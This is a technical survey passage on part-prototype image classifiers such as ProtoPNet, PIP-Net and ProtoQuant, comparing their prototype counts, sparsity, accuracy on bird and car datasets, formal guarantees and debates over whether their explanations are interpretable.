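To interpret an accuracy figure, readers need to know what data and labels the backbone was pretrained on, whether anyone checked that data for test images, and whether the backbone was trained further on the target task. A paper should also state the image size, whether the researchers cropped the images with annotated boxes, and which data they used to choose the final model. Image size matters because, as Nauta, van Bree and Seifert note, enlarging the images from 224 to 448 pixels has helped other models reach as much as 90.4 per cent accuracy on birds. Alongside the score, the paper should report how many models contribute to each prediction and the accuracy of a black-box counterpart that matches on all these points.

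ProtoPool's 85.5 per cent accuracy on birds is the mean of five separate runs of a single model. The backbone is a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist species labels and fine-tuned on CUB, with 224-pixel images prepared by ProtoPNet's cropping procedure. A result for the black-box counterpart, an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same weights and crops, is missing.

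## The number, sharing and sparsity of prototypes

Two part-prototype classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much a person has to look at. If it takes ten seconds to compare an image region with a prototype, six comparisons take a minute and 2,000 take five and a half hours. Moffett and colleagues argue that these models are hard to understand because they have so many prototypes.

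A model's *global size* is the number of prototypes it uses in total, and its *local size* is the number it uses in one prediction. A person has to inspect every prototype to audit the whole model, but only the prototypes used in a prediction to check that prediction.

Papers count local size in different ways. For ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, Nauta and colleagues give a local size of 2,000 and Turbé and colleagues give 10. All 2,000 prototypes can contribute to the scores of the 200 species, but only ten belong to the predicted species. Those ten are enough to see how the predicted species got its score, but seeing why it scored higher than every other species can take all 2,000.

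### Sharing prototypes between species

ProtoPNet gives each species its own ten prototypes, so twenty species with black wings may need twenty prototypes of a black wing. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes so that several species use the same one. Suppose a class score includes the term $w_B s_B$ for prototype B, and prototype A has nearly the same similarity as B on every image. Replacing B with A changes the class score by

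$$w_B\,(s_A - s_B)$$

which is close to zero. Merging near-duplicates is therefore almost free, but once they are gone, further merges have to join prototypes that respond differently.

In Nauta and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPShare reaches 74.7 per cent accuracy on birds with 400 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reaches 79.2 per cent with 2,000. On cars, ProtoPShare reaches 86.4 per cent with 480 prototypes, and ProtoPNet reaches 86.1 per cent with 1,960. Merging prototypes seems to lower accuracy by 4.5 points on birds and not at all on cars, although the comparison doesn't list the backbones used.

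During training, ProtoPool learns which classes share a prototype. All classes draw on a common pool, and each class has a fixed number of slots. Each slot starts as a weighted mixture of the prototypes in the pool, and training concentrates the weight on one of them. Because the weights are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them along with the prototypes and the backbone. With ten slots for each of 200 species, ProtoPool has 2,000 slots to fill from 202 prototypes, so each prototype would serve about ten species on average.

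### A tree of comparisons

ProtoTree puts one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree. The image goes one way if it matches the prototype strongly and the other way if the match is weak, until it reaches a leaf that holds a probability for each species. Although an explanation follows a single path, during training the image goes both ways, in proportion to the strength of the match, so that gradient descent can adjust every prototype.

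A complete tree with nine comparisons on every path would have $2^9 - 1 = 511$ branching points. After pruning, ProtoTree has 202 branching points on birds, and a path averages 8.3 comparisons.

Not all of those comparisons are matches. A path that takes the "weak match" branch five times relies largely on features the bird lacks, which is the reasoning by elimination that Chen and colleagues tried to avoid in ProtoPNet. A wrong turn at the top of a tree also rules out every leaf on the other side, whereas one bad comparison in a sum of ten changes only a tenth of the evidence.

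### Sparse scoring

In PIP-Net, the length of the backbone's feature vectors sets the maximum number of prototypes, which is 768 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Training then reduces how many of these prototypes the classes use.

For the first ten epochs PIP-Net ignores the species labels and trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image. If $z'_u$ and $z''_u$ are the softmax outputs for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is

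$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW} \sum_u \log(z'_u \cdot z''_u)$$

A patch's term in the alignment loss is zero only when both versions of the image assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. If both give 0.9 to one prototype and 0.1 to another, the patch adds 0.20 to the sum. If both divide the patch evenly between the same two prototypes, it adds 0.69, even though the two versions agree. The loss therefore favours all-or-nothing assignments, which are easier to read. A separate term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images. Without it, the network could minimise the alignment loss by assigning every patch to one prototype.

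Another 60 epochs add the species labels. If $p_d$ is the presence of prototype $d$ in the image and $w_{d,k}$ is its weight for class $k$, the score during training is

$$o_k = \log\left(\Big(\sum_d p_d\, w_{d,k}\Big)^2 + 1\right)$$

Nauta and colleagues explain the purpose of this formula with an example of three classes whose raw scores are 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3 per cent, so removing the weights behind the other two scores would barely reduce the training loss. The formula turns the scores into 0.89, 3.77 and 1.69, which lowers the second class's probability to about 85 per cent. Lowering the other two scores now reduces the loss noticeably, so training pushes the weights of irrelevant prototypes towards zero. After training, PIP-Net goes back to plain weighted sums.

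With ConvNeXt-Tiny, 495 prototypes remain in use for classifying birds. About 99.3 per cent of the 153,600 possible links between prototypes and species have a weight of zero. That leaves roughly 1,100 links, or five or six per species, which is few enough for a person to read the whole description of a species.

ProtoFM gets to a smaller size on a frozen backbone. Its loss penalises a ratio computed from the contributions $r_{d,n}$ that prototypes make to class scores:

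$$\frac{\left(\sum |r_{d,n}|\right)^2}{\sum r_{d,n}^2}$$

The ratio works like a count that gives little weight to tiny contributions. It is 4 for four contributions of 1, but about 1.2 for contributions of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. ProtoFM starts with 300 prototypes and ends with 74 on birds. In the FunnyBirds ablation, removing the penalty raised the local size from six to nine.

The table gives sizes and accuracy in per cent on CUB-200-2011, mostly as Nauta and colleagues report them. ProtoFM's row and ProtoPNet's local size of ten come from Turbé and colleagues. (Their own comparison lists ProtoPool with 495 prototypes, probably a slip, since PIP-Net has the same number there.)

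| Model | Accuracy | Global size | Local size, all species | Local size, predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7 | 400 | 400 | – |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 202 | 202 | – |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 202 | 8.3 | – |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 5 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 495 | 10 | 4 |
| ProtoFM, DINOv2 | 86.3 | 74 | – | 6 |

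The smallest models are among the most accurate, but they also have better backbones. ProtoTree and ProtoPool start from iNaturalist weights, and ProtoFM starts from DINOv2. The table therefore shows that a small model can be accurate, but not that shrinking a model preserves its accuracy.

### Turning size into a score

Willard and colleagues wanted a measure of size that a hyperparameter search could maximise together with accuracy. For $K$ classes and $P$ prototypes, each covering $H_P \times W_P$ positions of an $H \times W$ feature grid, they define sparsity as

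$$v_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{K + \dfrac{K}{HW}}{P + \dfrac{P\,H_P W_P}{HW}}$$

The numerator describes a minimal model with one prototype per class, each covering one position. If the actual model's prototypes also cover one position each, the formula reduces to $K/P$. For $K = 200$ classes, the score is 0.10 with $P = 2{,}000$ prototypes and about 0.79 with $P = 253$. Larger prototypes lower the score only slightly. With 2,000 prototypes of 3 by 3 positions on a 7 by 7 grid, it is about 0.09.

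Willard and colleagues give the range of the score as 0 to 1, which assumes at least one prototype per class. ProtoFM, with 74 shared prototypes, would score 2.7. The formula also ignores how many prototypes a single prediction involves. ProtoPool and ProtoTree would both score 0.99, although a prediction involves 202 prototypes in ProtoPool and about eight in ProtoTree.

Willard and colleagues ran their search again to maximise accuracy multiplied by the average of three scores: sparsity, consistency (whether a prototype keeps to one part of the bird) and stability (whether noise changes its match). On ResNet-50, this produced a cosine model with 253 prototypes and 86.2 per cent accuracy on full bird photographs, compared with 86.4 per cent when the search maximised accuracy alone. The same change lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on DenseNet-161 and 0.6 on VGG-19.

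About 1.3 prototypes per species can be enough, at least when the backbone is pretrained on iNaturalist and then trained along with the prototypes. Unlike a frozen backbone, such a backbone can rearrange its features so that the evidence for a species ends up near one or two vectors.

### Ten prototypes per species on a frozen backbone

ProtoQuant provides the clearest test of how few prototypes a frozen backbone allows. Janusz and colleagues trained it on CUB-200-2011 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and a codebook of 3,000 prototypes. They then kept only the $k$ largest weights for each species, set the rest to zero, and removed any prototype that no species still used.

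In the "fixed codes" columns below, the codebook entries stay as they were before pruning. In the "tuned codes" columns, Janusz and colleagues trained the codebook further after pruning.

| Codes per species | Fixed codes: accuracy | Codes left | Tuned codes: accuracy | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.12 | 2,724 | – | – |
| 30 | 82.78 | 2,323 | – | – |
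| 20 | 77.48 | 1,954 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.21 | 1,286 | 86.07 | 1,498 |
| 8 | 62.72 | 1,111 | 84.78 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 786 | 78.24 | 786 |
| 1 | 31.26 | 185 | 42.03 | 182 |

Limiting each species to ten codes lowers accuracy by 20.6 points, and tuning recovers 18.9 of those points. The tuning changed the codebook vectors and left the backbone frozen. Janusz and colleagues don't state whether they also retrained the weights between codes and species.

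The limit per species matters far more than the total number of codes. In a separate experiment where each species could use every code, ProtoQuant scored 86.0 per cent with 500 codes and 87.4 per cent with 128,000. The pruned model has 1,286 codes but is 19 points less accurate than the 500-code model. A small total therefore doesn't mean that each species uses few codes.

When each species depends on only one code, sharing codes is enough to limit accuracy. If two species share a code with value $s$, their scores are $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$, so the species with the larger weight always scores higher. Only 185 codes remain for 200 species, so there are at least 15 species that the model can never predict before tuning.

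### Information spread across many features

Janusz and colleagues conclude that the information in a frozen feature space is spread across many prototypes. A simplified calculation shows why that would make pruning so harmful. Suppose two species differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of 100 independent features. Adding up $n$ of these features separates the species by $0.4\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. With all 100, the separation is 4, and a threshold halfway between the species misclassifies about 2 per cent of images. With ten, the separation is 1.26, and the error rate is about 26 per cent.

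A single feature equal to the sum of the 100 would separate the species just as well as all 100 do together. Tuning the codes can have a similar effect, because the cosine between a feature vector and a code weights the vector's entries by the code's entries. Changing a code changes which mixture of the backbone's outputs it measures, so ten tuned codes can combine evidence that was previously divided among many.

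DINO-QPM provides related evidence, although its features are not prototypes. It reaches 88.3 per cent accuracy on birds with its usual five features per species, and Zimmermann and colleagues report the same accuracy with four features per species from a shared set of forty. Adding layers to the small trained network in front of these features had no measurable effect on a dense version of the model, but it greatly raised accuracy when each species had only a few features. The frozen vectors contain enough information to describe a species with a few features, but a trained transformation has to collect it first.

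The ProtoQuant experiment probably makes the information look more widely spread than it is. The class weights were trained with 3,000 codes, and the best weights for ten codes may be quite different. A useful control would refit the class weights after pruning while keeping the codes fixed. If accuracy recovered to 80 per cent, much of the original loss would have come from badly chosen weights.

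Removing unused codes may also change the predictions, although Janusz and colleagues describe the predictions as identical. ProtoQuant's softmax divides each patch among all the codes, including the unused ones, which have no weight for any species. Suppose code A has a share of 0.5 at its best position, where unused codes take 0.1, and code B has 0.3 at its best position, where unused codes take 0.6. Removing the unused codes raises A to 0.56 and B to 0.75, so B overtakes A.

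ProtoQuant first fine-tunes the backbone on bird labels, so the network in this experiment was also not a general-purpose one. The evidence might be spread even more widely in features never trained on species.

### How much of the score the displayed prototypes explain

A printed explanation usually shows three or four prototypes, whatever the local size. Turbé and colleagues report that the displayed prototypes often account for less than half of the final score. They propose printing a measure called Score Explained by Composition, or SEC, on every explanation. For a predicted class $d$ and a set $S$ of displayed prototypes,

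$$\text{SEC} = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} r_{d,n}}{\sum_{n} r_{d,n}}$$

where $r_{d,n}$ is again the contribution of prototype $n$ to the score of class $d$. If the four displayed prototypes add up to 3 and the full score is 10, SEC is 30 per cent, and the reader knows that most of the evidence is missing.

Turbé and colleagues found that ProtoViT had an average of 504 prototypes with non-zero importance on FunnyBirds, compared with 20 for ST-ProtoPNet, six for ProtoFM and two for PIP-Net. They attribute ProtoViT's high number to its lack of any sparsity constraint. However, they list its local size on CUB as ten, the number of prototypes its design assigns to each class.

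Even when 504 prototypes contribute to a score, the few that are displayed may explain most of it. If four contributed 1 each and the other 500 contributed 0.002 each, the top four would explain 80 per cent of the score. If all 504 contributed equally, the top four would explain 0.8 per cent. SEC distinguishes these cases, unlike a count of non-zero contributions, so average SEC values for each model would be useful beside the local sizes.

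An explanation with a high SEC can still omit the prototypes that decided the label. Suppose an image scores 10 for cardinal and 9 for tanager, and four shared prototypes contribute 8 to each score. An explanation of the cardinal label that shows only these four has an SEC of 80 per cent, but the whole difference between the two scores comes from prototypes that the reader cannot see. Models that share prototypes between classes are especially prone to this problem. An explanation could avoid it by also showing the contributions to the runner-up class.

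### Several prototypes for one feature

A model can also have fewer distinct prototypes than its total count, because some prototypes duplicate others. Nauta and colleagues show two ProtoPNet prototypes whose closest patches look like duplicates. If three prototypes of a species all respond to the same red crest, a reader sees three matches and may take them for three separate pieces of evidence, but the class score is the same as with one crest prototype of three times the weight.

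Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace this redundancy to *neural collapse*, a pattern that other researchers have described late in the training of ordinary classifiers. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a network for making the images of a class more alike and the classes more distinct. In the limit, the variation within a class disappears, and every feature vector of class $c$ equals the class mean $\mu_c$. The prototypes then have only one place to go:

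$$p_{c,k} \to \mu_c \quad \text{for every } k$$

Ten prototypes would all become the same vector, so the matrix that contains them would have a rank of 1.

Many earlier models add a penalty for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the pressure from cross-entropy can overpower it. Their model, AMP, instead forces the prototypes of each class to be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. With $u_k$ for a prototype and $z_u$ for the feature vector at position $u$, the class score is

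$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k \sigma_k \max_u\,(u_k \cdot z_u)^2$$

The weights $\sigma_k$ cannot be negative, and small ones become exactly zero during training. AMP starts with ten prototypes per class, but after training most bird images activate three and most car images activate four.

Keeping prototypes at right angles to each other prevents them from being identical but doesn't guarantee that they represent different bird parts. For example, if a feature vector is (3, 4) and two prototypes lie along the axes, the squared matches are 9 and 16, which add up to 25. If both prototypes turn by 45 degrees, the matches become 24.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 25. At a single position with equal weights, both pairs of prototypes therefore get the same score, even if only one pair corresponds to a head and a wing. Jia and colleagues add two penalties for this reason, one on prototypes that respond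 all over the image and one on prototypes that respond in the same place. Squaring also means that a feature vector that points exactly away from a prototype scores as high as a perfect match.

On bird images with ResNet-50, AMP reaches 88.4 per cent accuracy. Removing the right-angle constraint lowers accuracy to 85.2 per cent and consistency from 76.8 to 65.0. This is good evidence that the constraint helps, but weaker evidence that prototype collapse is the problem it solves. Measuring the variation within classes and the rank of the prototypes during training would test for collapse directly.

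ProtoQuant's results suggest that real networks can stay well short of the limit. It used a ConvNeXt-Tiny already trained on bird species. If the feature vectors of each species had collapsed to a single point, one code per species should have been nearly enough, but accuracy with one code per species was 31 per cent, or 42 per cent after tuning. The features of a frozen backbone cannot collapse further while the head trains, though several prototypes can still converge to the same feature.

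### What a single prototype can hide

Fewer prototypes don't always make a model easier to understand, because each may have to represent more. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip-art pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. A readable model would have one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But if training favors few prototypes, the backbone could learn to give suns and dogs the same feature vector, so that a single prototype covers both. The model would be smaller and still accurate, but a reader who saw a picture of a sun beside the prototype wouldn't know that it also responded to dogs.

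Freezing the backbone removes the easiest way to do this, since the vectors for suns and dogs can no longer move closer together. A prototype could still end up between them. If the two vectors are at right angles, a prototype halfway between has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Projection would expose the compromise by moving the prototype onto one real patch, but ProtoQuant has no projection step. Part of the accuracy of its tuned codes may therefore come from such mixtures. Checking whether the patches closest to each code look less alike after tuning would help to test this.

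Among older models, those with fewer prototypes tend to have less consistent ones. Nauta and colleagues looked at the ten test patches most similar to each prototype and measured how often they contained the same labelled bird part. The average was 0.46 for ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, 0.43 for ProtoPShare with 400, 0.36 for ProtoPool with 202 and 0.14 for ProtoTree with 202. ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number of prototypes, so that number can't be the only cause. PIP-Net on ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 0.93 with 495 prototypes, probably helped by its alignment loss, which directly rewards consistent assignments.

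A model's explanations can use a few consistent prototypes and still miss the parts that distinguish one class from another. Of the four models that Turbé and colleagues tested on FunnyBirds, PIP-Net had the smallest local size and the most consistent prototypes, but it scored zero on a measure of whether explanations pick out those parts. ProtoViT, with 504 prototypes, scored 0.92, and ProtoFM, with six, scored 0.99.

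## What the structure of the head guarantees

Some properties of a part-prototype classifier follow from the formulas of its head and therefore hold for every image. The main one is that a class score equals the sum of the contributions from the prototypes. The final layer in Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet has no constant term, so a complete list of contributions leaves nothing out. The lead of class $c$ over class $k$ is also a sum:

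$$\text{score}_c - \text{score}_k = \sum_j (w_{c,j} - w_{k,j})\, s_j$$

If a prototype has a similarity of 4 and weights of 1 for $c$ and 0 for $k$, deleting it reduces the lead of $c$ over $k$ by exactly 4. Deleting it has no such fixed effect on the probability of $c$. With two classes, reducing the lead from 4 to 0 lowers that probability from 98 to 50 per cent, but reducing the lead from 12 to 8 barely changes the probability.

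The formula also shows that only differences between weights affect the label. Let $S_c$ be the total similarity of the prototypes that belong to class $c$. ProtoPNet's initial weights of 1 and −0.5 give class $c$ a lead of $1.5\,(S_c - S_k)$ over class $k$, and weights of 1 and 0 give it a lead of $S_c - S_k$. Both sets of weights always choose the same class, although only the negative weights look like reasoning by elimination.

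### The projection theorem

Projection moves each prototype onto a real training patch, which changes the similarities and could change a label. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for images that the model classified correctly before projection. Their theorem depends on a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and has four conditions:

- The image's nearest feature vector to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
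- Each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its distance from that feature vector. For prototypes of the correct class, the fraction is at most $\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1$. For the others, it is at most the smaller of that value and $1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$, less a tiny constant.
- Before projection, every prototype of the correct class is within a distance of $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ of some feature vector in the image.
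- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for all others.

The score of the correct class can then fall by at most $\Delta_{\max}$, and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount:

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

The label cannot change if the lead over the runner-up was at least $2\Delta_{\max}$.

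For ten prototypes per class and $\delta = 0.5$, the required lead is 16.2. Prototypes of the correct class may move by up to 22 per cent of their distance from the image's feature vector, and those of other classes by up to 18 per cent. A smaller $\delta$ lowers the required lead only slightly, because $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is always greater than 2. The theorem therefore requires a lead of more than $20 \log 2$, or 13.9, however little the prototypes move. A lead of that size makes the correct class over a million times as probable as the runner-up.

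Such leads are possible. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an image of a clay colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. If all ten pairs of prototypes differed by that much, the lead would be about 25. But the theorem doesn't cover many predictions that most people would call confident. The condition on movement is also hardest to meet for the best matches, because the closer a prototype is to the image, the less it is allowed to move.

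The condition on the weights does not weaken the guarantee, because ProtoPNet's weights are still 1 and −0.5 at the first projection, which multiplies both the lead and the possible change in it by 1.5. Willard and colleagues warn that, in practice, projection can reduce accuracy early in training, before the effect stabilises. They therefore track accuracy both just before projection and at projection to decide when to end training.

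The theorem is about vectors and labels, and it doesn't show that patches with nearby vectors look alike. Suppose a backbone gives a twig and a striped feather almost the same feature vector. Projection could move a prototype that responds to feathers onto the twig without changing any label, and every explanation that uses this prototype would then show the twig. Elhadri and colleagues note that theoretical analysis is rarer in newer papers, and that the existing analysis covers only the properties of prototype representations after projection.

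### A head that can reproduce any linear classifier

An exact sum is less informative if almost any set of prototypes could produce the same scores. This happens in a simplified head. (The derivation is an original illustration, not a published result.)

Suppose that similarity is the dot product $z_u \cdot p_j$, that the head averages similarities over all positions instead of taking the maximum, and that the weights can have any value. If $\bar z$ is the average feature vector of the image, then

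$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\,(\bar z \cdot p_j) = \bar z \cdot \Big(\sum_j w_{k,j}\, p_j\Big)$$

An ordinary head computes $\bar z \cdot v_k$, with one vector $v_k$ per class. The two heads agree on every image if $v_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, p_j$. Suitable weights exist for every possible $v_k$ if the prototypes *span* the feature space, which means that weighted sums of them can produce any vector in it. For this, the matrix of prototypes must have rank $D$, the number of values in a feature vector. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for birds and a $D$ of 128, 256 or 512, so it has far more prototypes than it would need to span the space.

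For example, an ordinary head in two dimensions might have the class vectors (2, −1) for cardinal and (−1, 3) for jay. The prototypes might come from two patches without a bird, a twig with the vector (3, 1) and sky with the vector (1, 2). The cardinal vector is twig − sky and the jay vector is 2 × sky − twig, so these two prototypes can reproduce both class vectors.

For an image with an average feature vector of (4, 1), the ordinary head gives 7 for cardinal and −1 for jay. The image has a similarity of 13 to the twig and 6 to the sky, so the prototype head also gives 13 − 6 = 7 for cardinal and 12 − 13 = −1 for jay.

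The printed explanation for cardinal would list +13 for the twig and −6 for the sky. A different pair of prototypes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would contribute +8 and −1 to the same total. Both explanations are exact, and the predictions are identical on every image, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### What pooling, non-negative weights and sparsity change

Maximum pooling breaks this equivalence. Take an image with two positions whose vectors are (6, −2) and (2, 4). The average is still (4, 1), but the best matches are now 16 for the twig and 10 for the sky, which gives scores of 6 for cardinal and 4 for jay. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 8 and 6. The two pairs of prototypes give different scores, and neither pair reproduces the ordinary head, so the choice of prototypes now matters. The equivalence nearly holds if all positions in an image have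 nearly the same vector, because the maximum and the average are then nearly equal.

Requiring non-negative weights does not by itself restrict a classifier's predictions, because adding the same constant to every class's weight for a prototype raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example with the twig and the sky, adding 1 to all four weights removes the negative ones. The cardinal score becomes twice the twig similarity, and the jay score becomes three times the sky similarity. For the original image, the scores change from 7 and −1 to 26 and 18, which still differ by 8, so the predictions are the same. This also works with maximum pooling. Non-negative weights restrict the predictions only when combined with another constraint, such as a rule that a prototype must have zero weight for every class but its own.

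Sparsity can be such a constraint. Suppose each species may use only one of the two prototypes, with a non-negative weight. If cardinal uses the twig and jay uses the sky, the difference between their class vectors is $w_1(3, 1) - w_2(1, 2)$. This can equal the (3, −4) of the ordinary head above, but not (1, 1), which would require a negative weight, $w_2 = -0.4$. The other ways of assigning the prototypes cannot give (1, 1) either. In 512 dimensions, ten fixed prototypes per class cannot produce most class vectors.

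But if training can place the prototypes anywhere, the simplified head needs only one per class, because that prototype can equal $v_k$. Sparsity therefore restricts a head most when its prototypes must also stay at real patches. The pruning experiment with ProtoQuant fits this pattern, although its head is not linear. Limiting each species to ten codes lowered accuracy, and tuning the codes recovered most of the loss.

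### How many prototypes settle a label

A typical explanation shows only the prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether these prototypes are enough to determine the label. An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of facts about an image's features or similarities that guarantees the label, meaning that the model must give the same label to every image that shares these facts.

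They illustrate the problem with a model for two species of penguin. The names of the prototypes are only for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

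The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that shows only the top prototype contains a royal beak with a similarity of 8, which implies that no other similarity exceeds 8. The same explanation would fit another image with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, but emperor would score higher on that image, 137 to 115.

To rule out such cases, the algorithm computes the worst one. It gives each unlisted prototype the highest permitted similarity if it supports the rival class and zero if it supports the predicted class. With only the royal beak listed, the worst-case scores are 216 for emperor and 120 for royal, so the label is not yet certain. The algorithm then adds the prototype with the next highest similarity, the yellow neck patch, which lowers the similarity limit for unlisted prototypes from 8 to 3. The worst-case scores become 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so these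 two prototypes guarantee the label. The second prototype is evidence for the wrong species, but listing it helps because it limits how similar every unlisted prototype can be.

With more classes, the algorithm continues until no other class can win. Soria and colleagues applied it to one ProtoPNet per dataset, each trained with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed.

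| Dataset | All images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations with ten prototypes are misleading for these models. The averages support this conclusion well for birds but poorly for cars. Correctly classified car images need 12.3 prototypes on average, but most of them could need fewer than ten if a few need very many. The share of images that need more than ten would be a better statistic.

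Wrong predictions take more prototypes to explain than correct ones, probably because the predicted class tends to have only a narrow lead over the others. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty.

The counts may also be higher than necessary, because the worst case lets every unlisted prototype vary independently. If two prototypes represent nearly the same red crest, no image can match one perfectly and the other not at all, but the worst case still includes that combination.

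A more complex version of the method uses the geometry of the feature space to exclude such cases. It lists pairs of an image position and a prototype, with the distance between them. If a feature vector is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and A is at a distance of 5 from prototype B, the vector must be between 4 and 6 from B. Its similarity to B is then at most 0.06 on ProtoPNet's scale. Two known distances place the vector on the intersection of two spheres, and further distances can narrow the region. Once the label is certain, the algorithm tries to remove each pair in turn, so that every remaining pair is necessary. Neither version uses the computationally demanding logical solvers that formal pixel-level explanations rely on.

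On birds, the version based on the triangle inequality needed an average of 671 position-prototype pairs to explain a correct prediction. For incorrect predictions, it needed all 98,000 pairs (49 positions × 2,000 prototypes). These explanations come with a guarantee, but they are too long for anyone to read.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cosine similarity, Gaussian prototypes, PIP-Net and ProtoPool. The simpler algorithm, which adds prototypes in order of similarity, gave these results on birds. The last column shows the mean and standard deviation.

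| Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4 | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 ± 38 |

ProtoPNet needs over seventeen times as many prototypes as PIP-Net but is only 1.2 points more accurate. In three of the five models, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so most images probably need far fewer prototypes than the mean.

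Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's result to its sparse, non-negative final layer. One of their algorithms uses this layer directly, starting with all the prototypes that have a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. Because PIP-Net's similarities cannot exceed 1, a rival's score is at most its contributions from the listed prototypes plus its weights on all the unlisted ones. The algorithm then adds the prototype that most reduces the strongest rival's maximum score. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, this takes 30 prototypes, compared with 131 for the simpler algorithm. But on birds it takes 28 per cent of PIP-Net's prototypes, compared with 2.3 per cent for the simpler algorithm.

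Explanations can be short even without a sparse final layer. TesNet needed 4.4 per cent of its prototypes on Pets. If the model has ten prototypes per breed, as its results on flowers imply, that is about 16, fewer than PIP-Net's 30.

All these guarantees cover only what happens after the similarities are computed, so they would also hold for an image of random noise that happened to produce the right similarities for a royal penguin.

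### Whether an exact explanation is an intelligible one

Researchers disagree about how much these structural guarantees count towards interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, co-wrote both the original ProtoPNet paper and Willard and colleagues' paper, which defend prototype explanations on the grounds that, unlike post-hoc ones, they are part of the computation. Willard and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning as a visible comparison followed by "a simple product and sum of numbers", each part of which a person can audit.

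The argument is sound for the product and the sum. But the vectors being compared come from the backbone, which, according to a caption in Willard and colleagues' paper, "can be any black box vision model". The simplified head with the twig and the sky also meets their standard, since its prototypes are real patches and its contributions add up exactly. Yet its explanation would not help anyone tell a cardinal from a jay. When an explanation is part of the computation, the contributions it lists are real, but they aren't necessarily meaningful.

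Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. This is evidence that prototypes have meaning, but it is an observation about trained models, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, set a higher standard by requiring a description to be simple, to use vocabulary that is meaningful to the user, and to match the model's internal reasoning. They conclude that ProtoPNet should treat two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They argue that pointing out a resemblance explains a decision only if the model and the person judge similarity for the same reasons. Otherwise, the person has to make sense of the feature vectors, which come from a network that nobody can interpret.

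The gap is real, but the condition is too strict as a test of usefulness. An ornithologist can teach a beginner by pointing, even though the two disagree about which sparrows look alike. A model might also disagree with people only on unusual images and agree with them on nearly all the photographs it will ever classify. The condition is also too weak to guarantee that a model and a person agree for the same reasons. If every red patch in a dataset were also striped, a model that compared stripes would always agree with a person who compared colours.

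Hoffmann and colleagues found failures in both directions when they altered images slightly. They accept that ProtoPNets usually produce understandable decisions, and present their paper as a call for caution rather than a rejection of prototypes.

A third approach treats interpretability as several properties that researchers can measure separately. Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons people call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two but not the third. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype models are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because nothing in training gives the prototypes a meaning that humans understand.

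This approach has the advantage of making claims of interpretability falsifiable. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the measures, and Elhadri and colleagues report no consensus on them. Combining several measures into one score can also hide a failure, such as PIP-Net's score of zero on FunnyBirds for picking out distinguishing parts.

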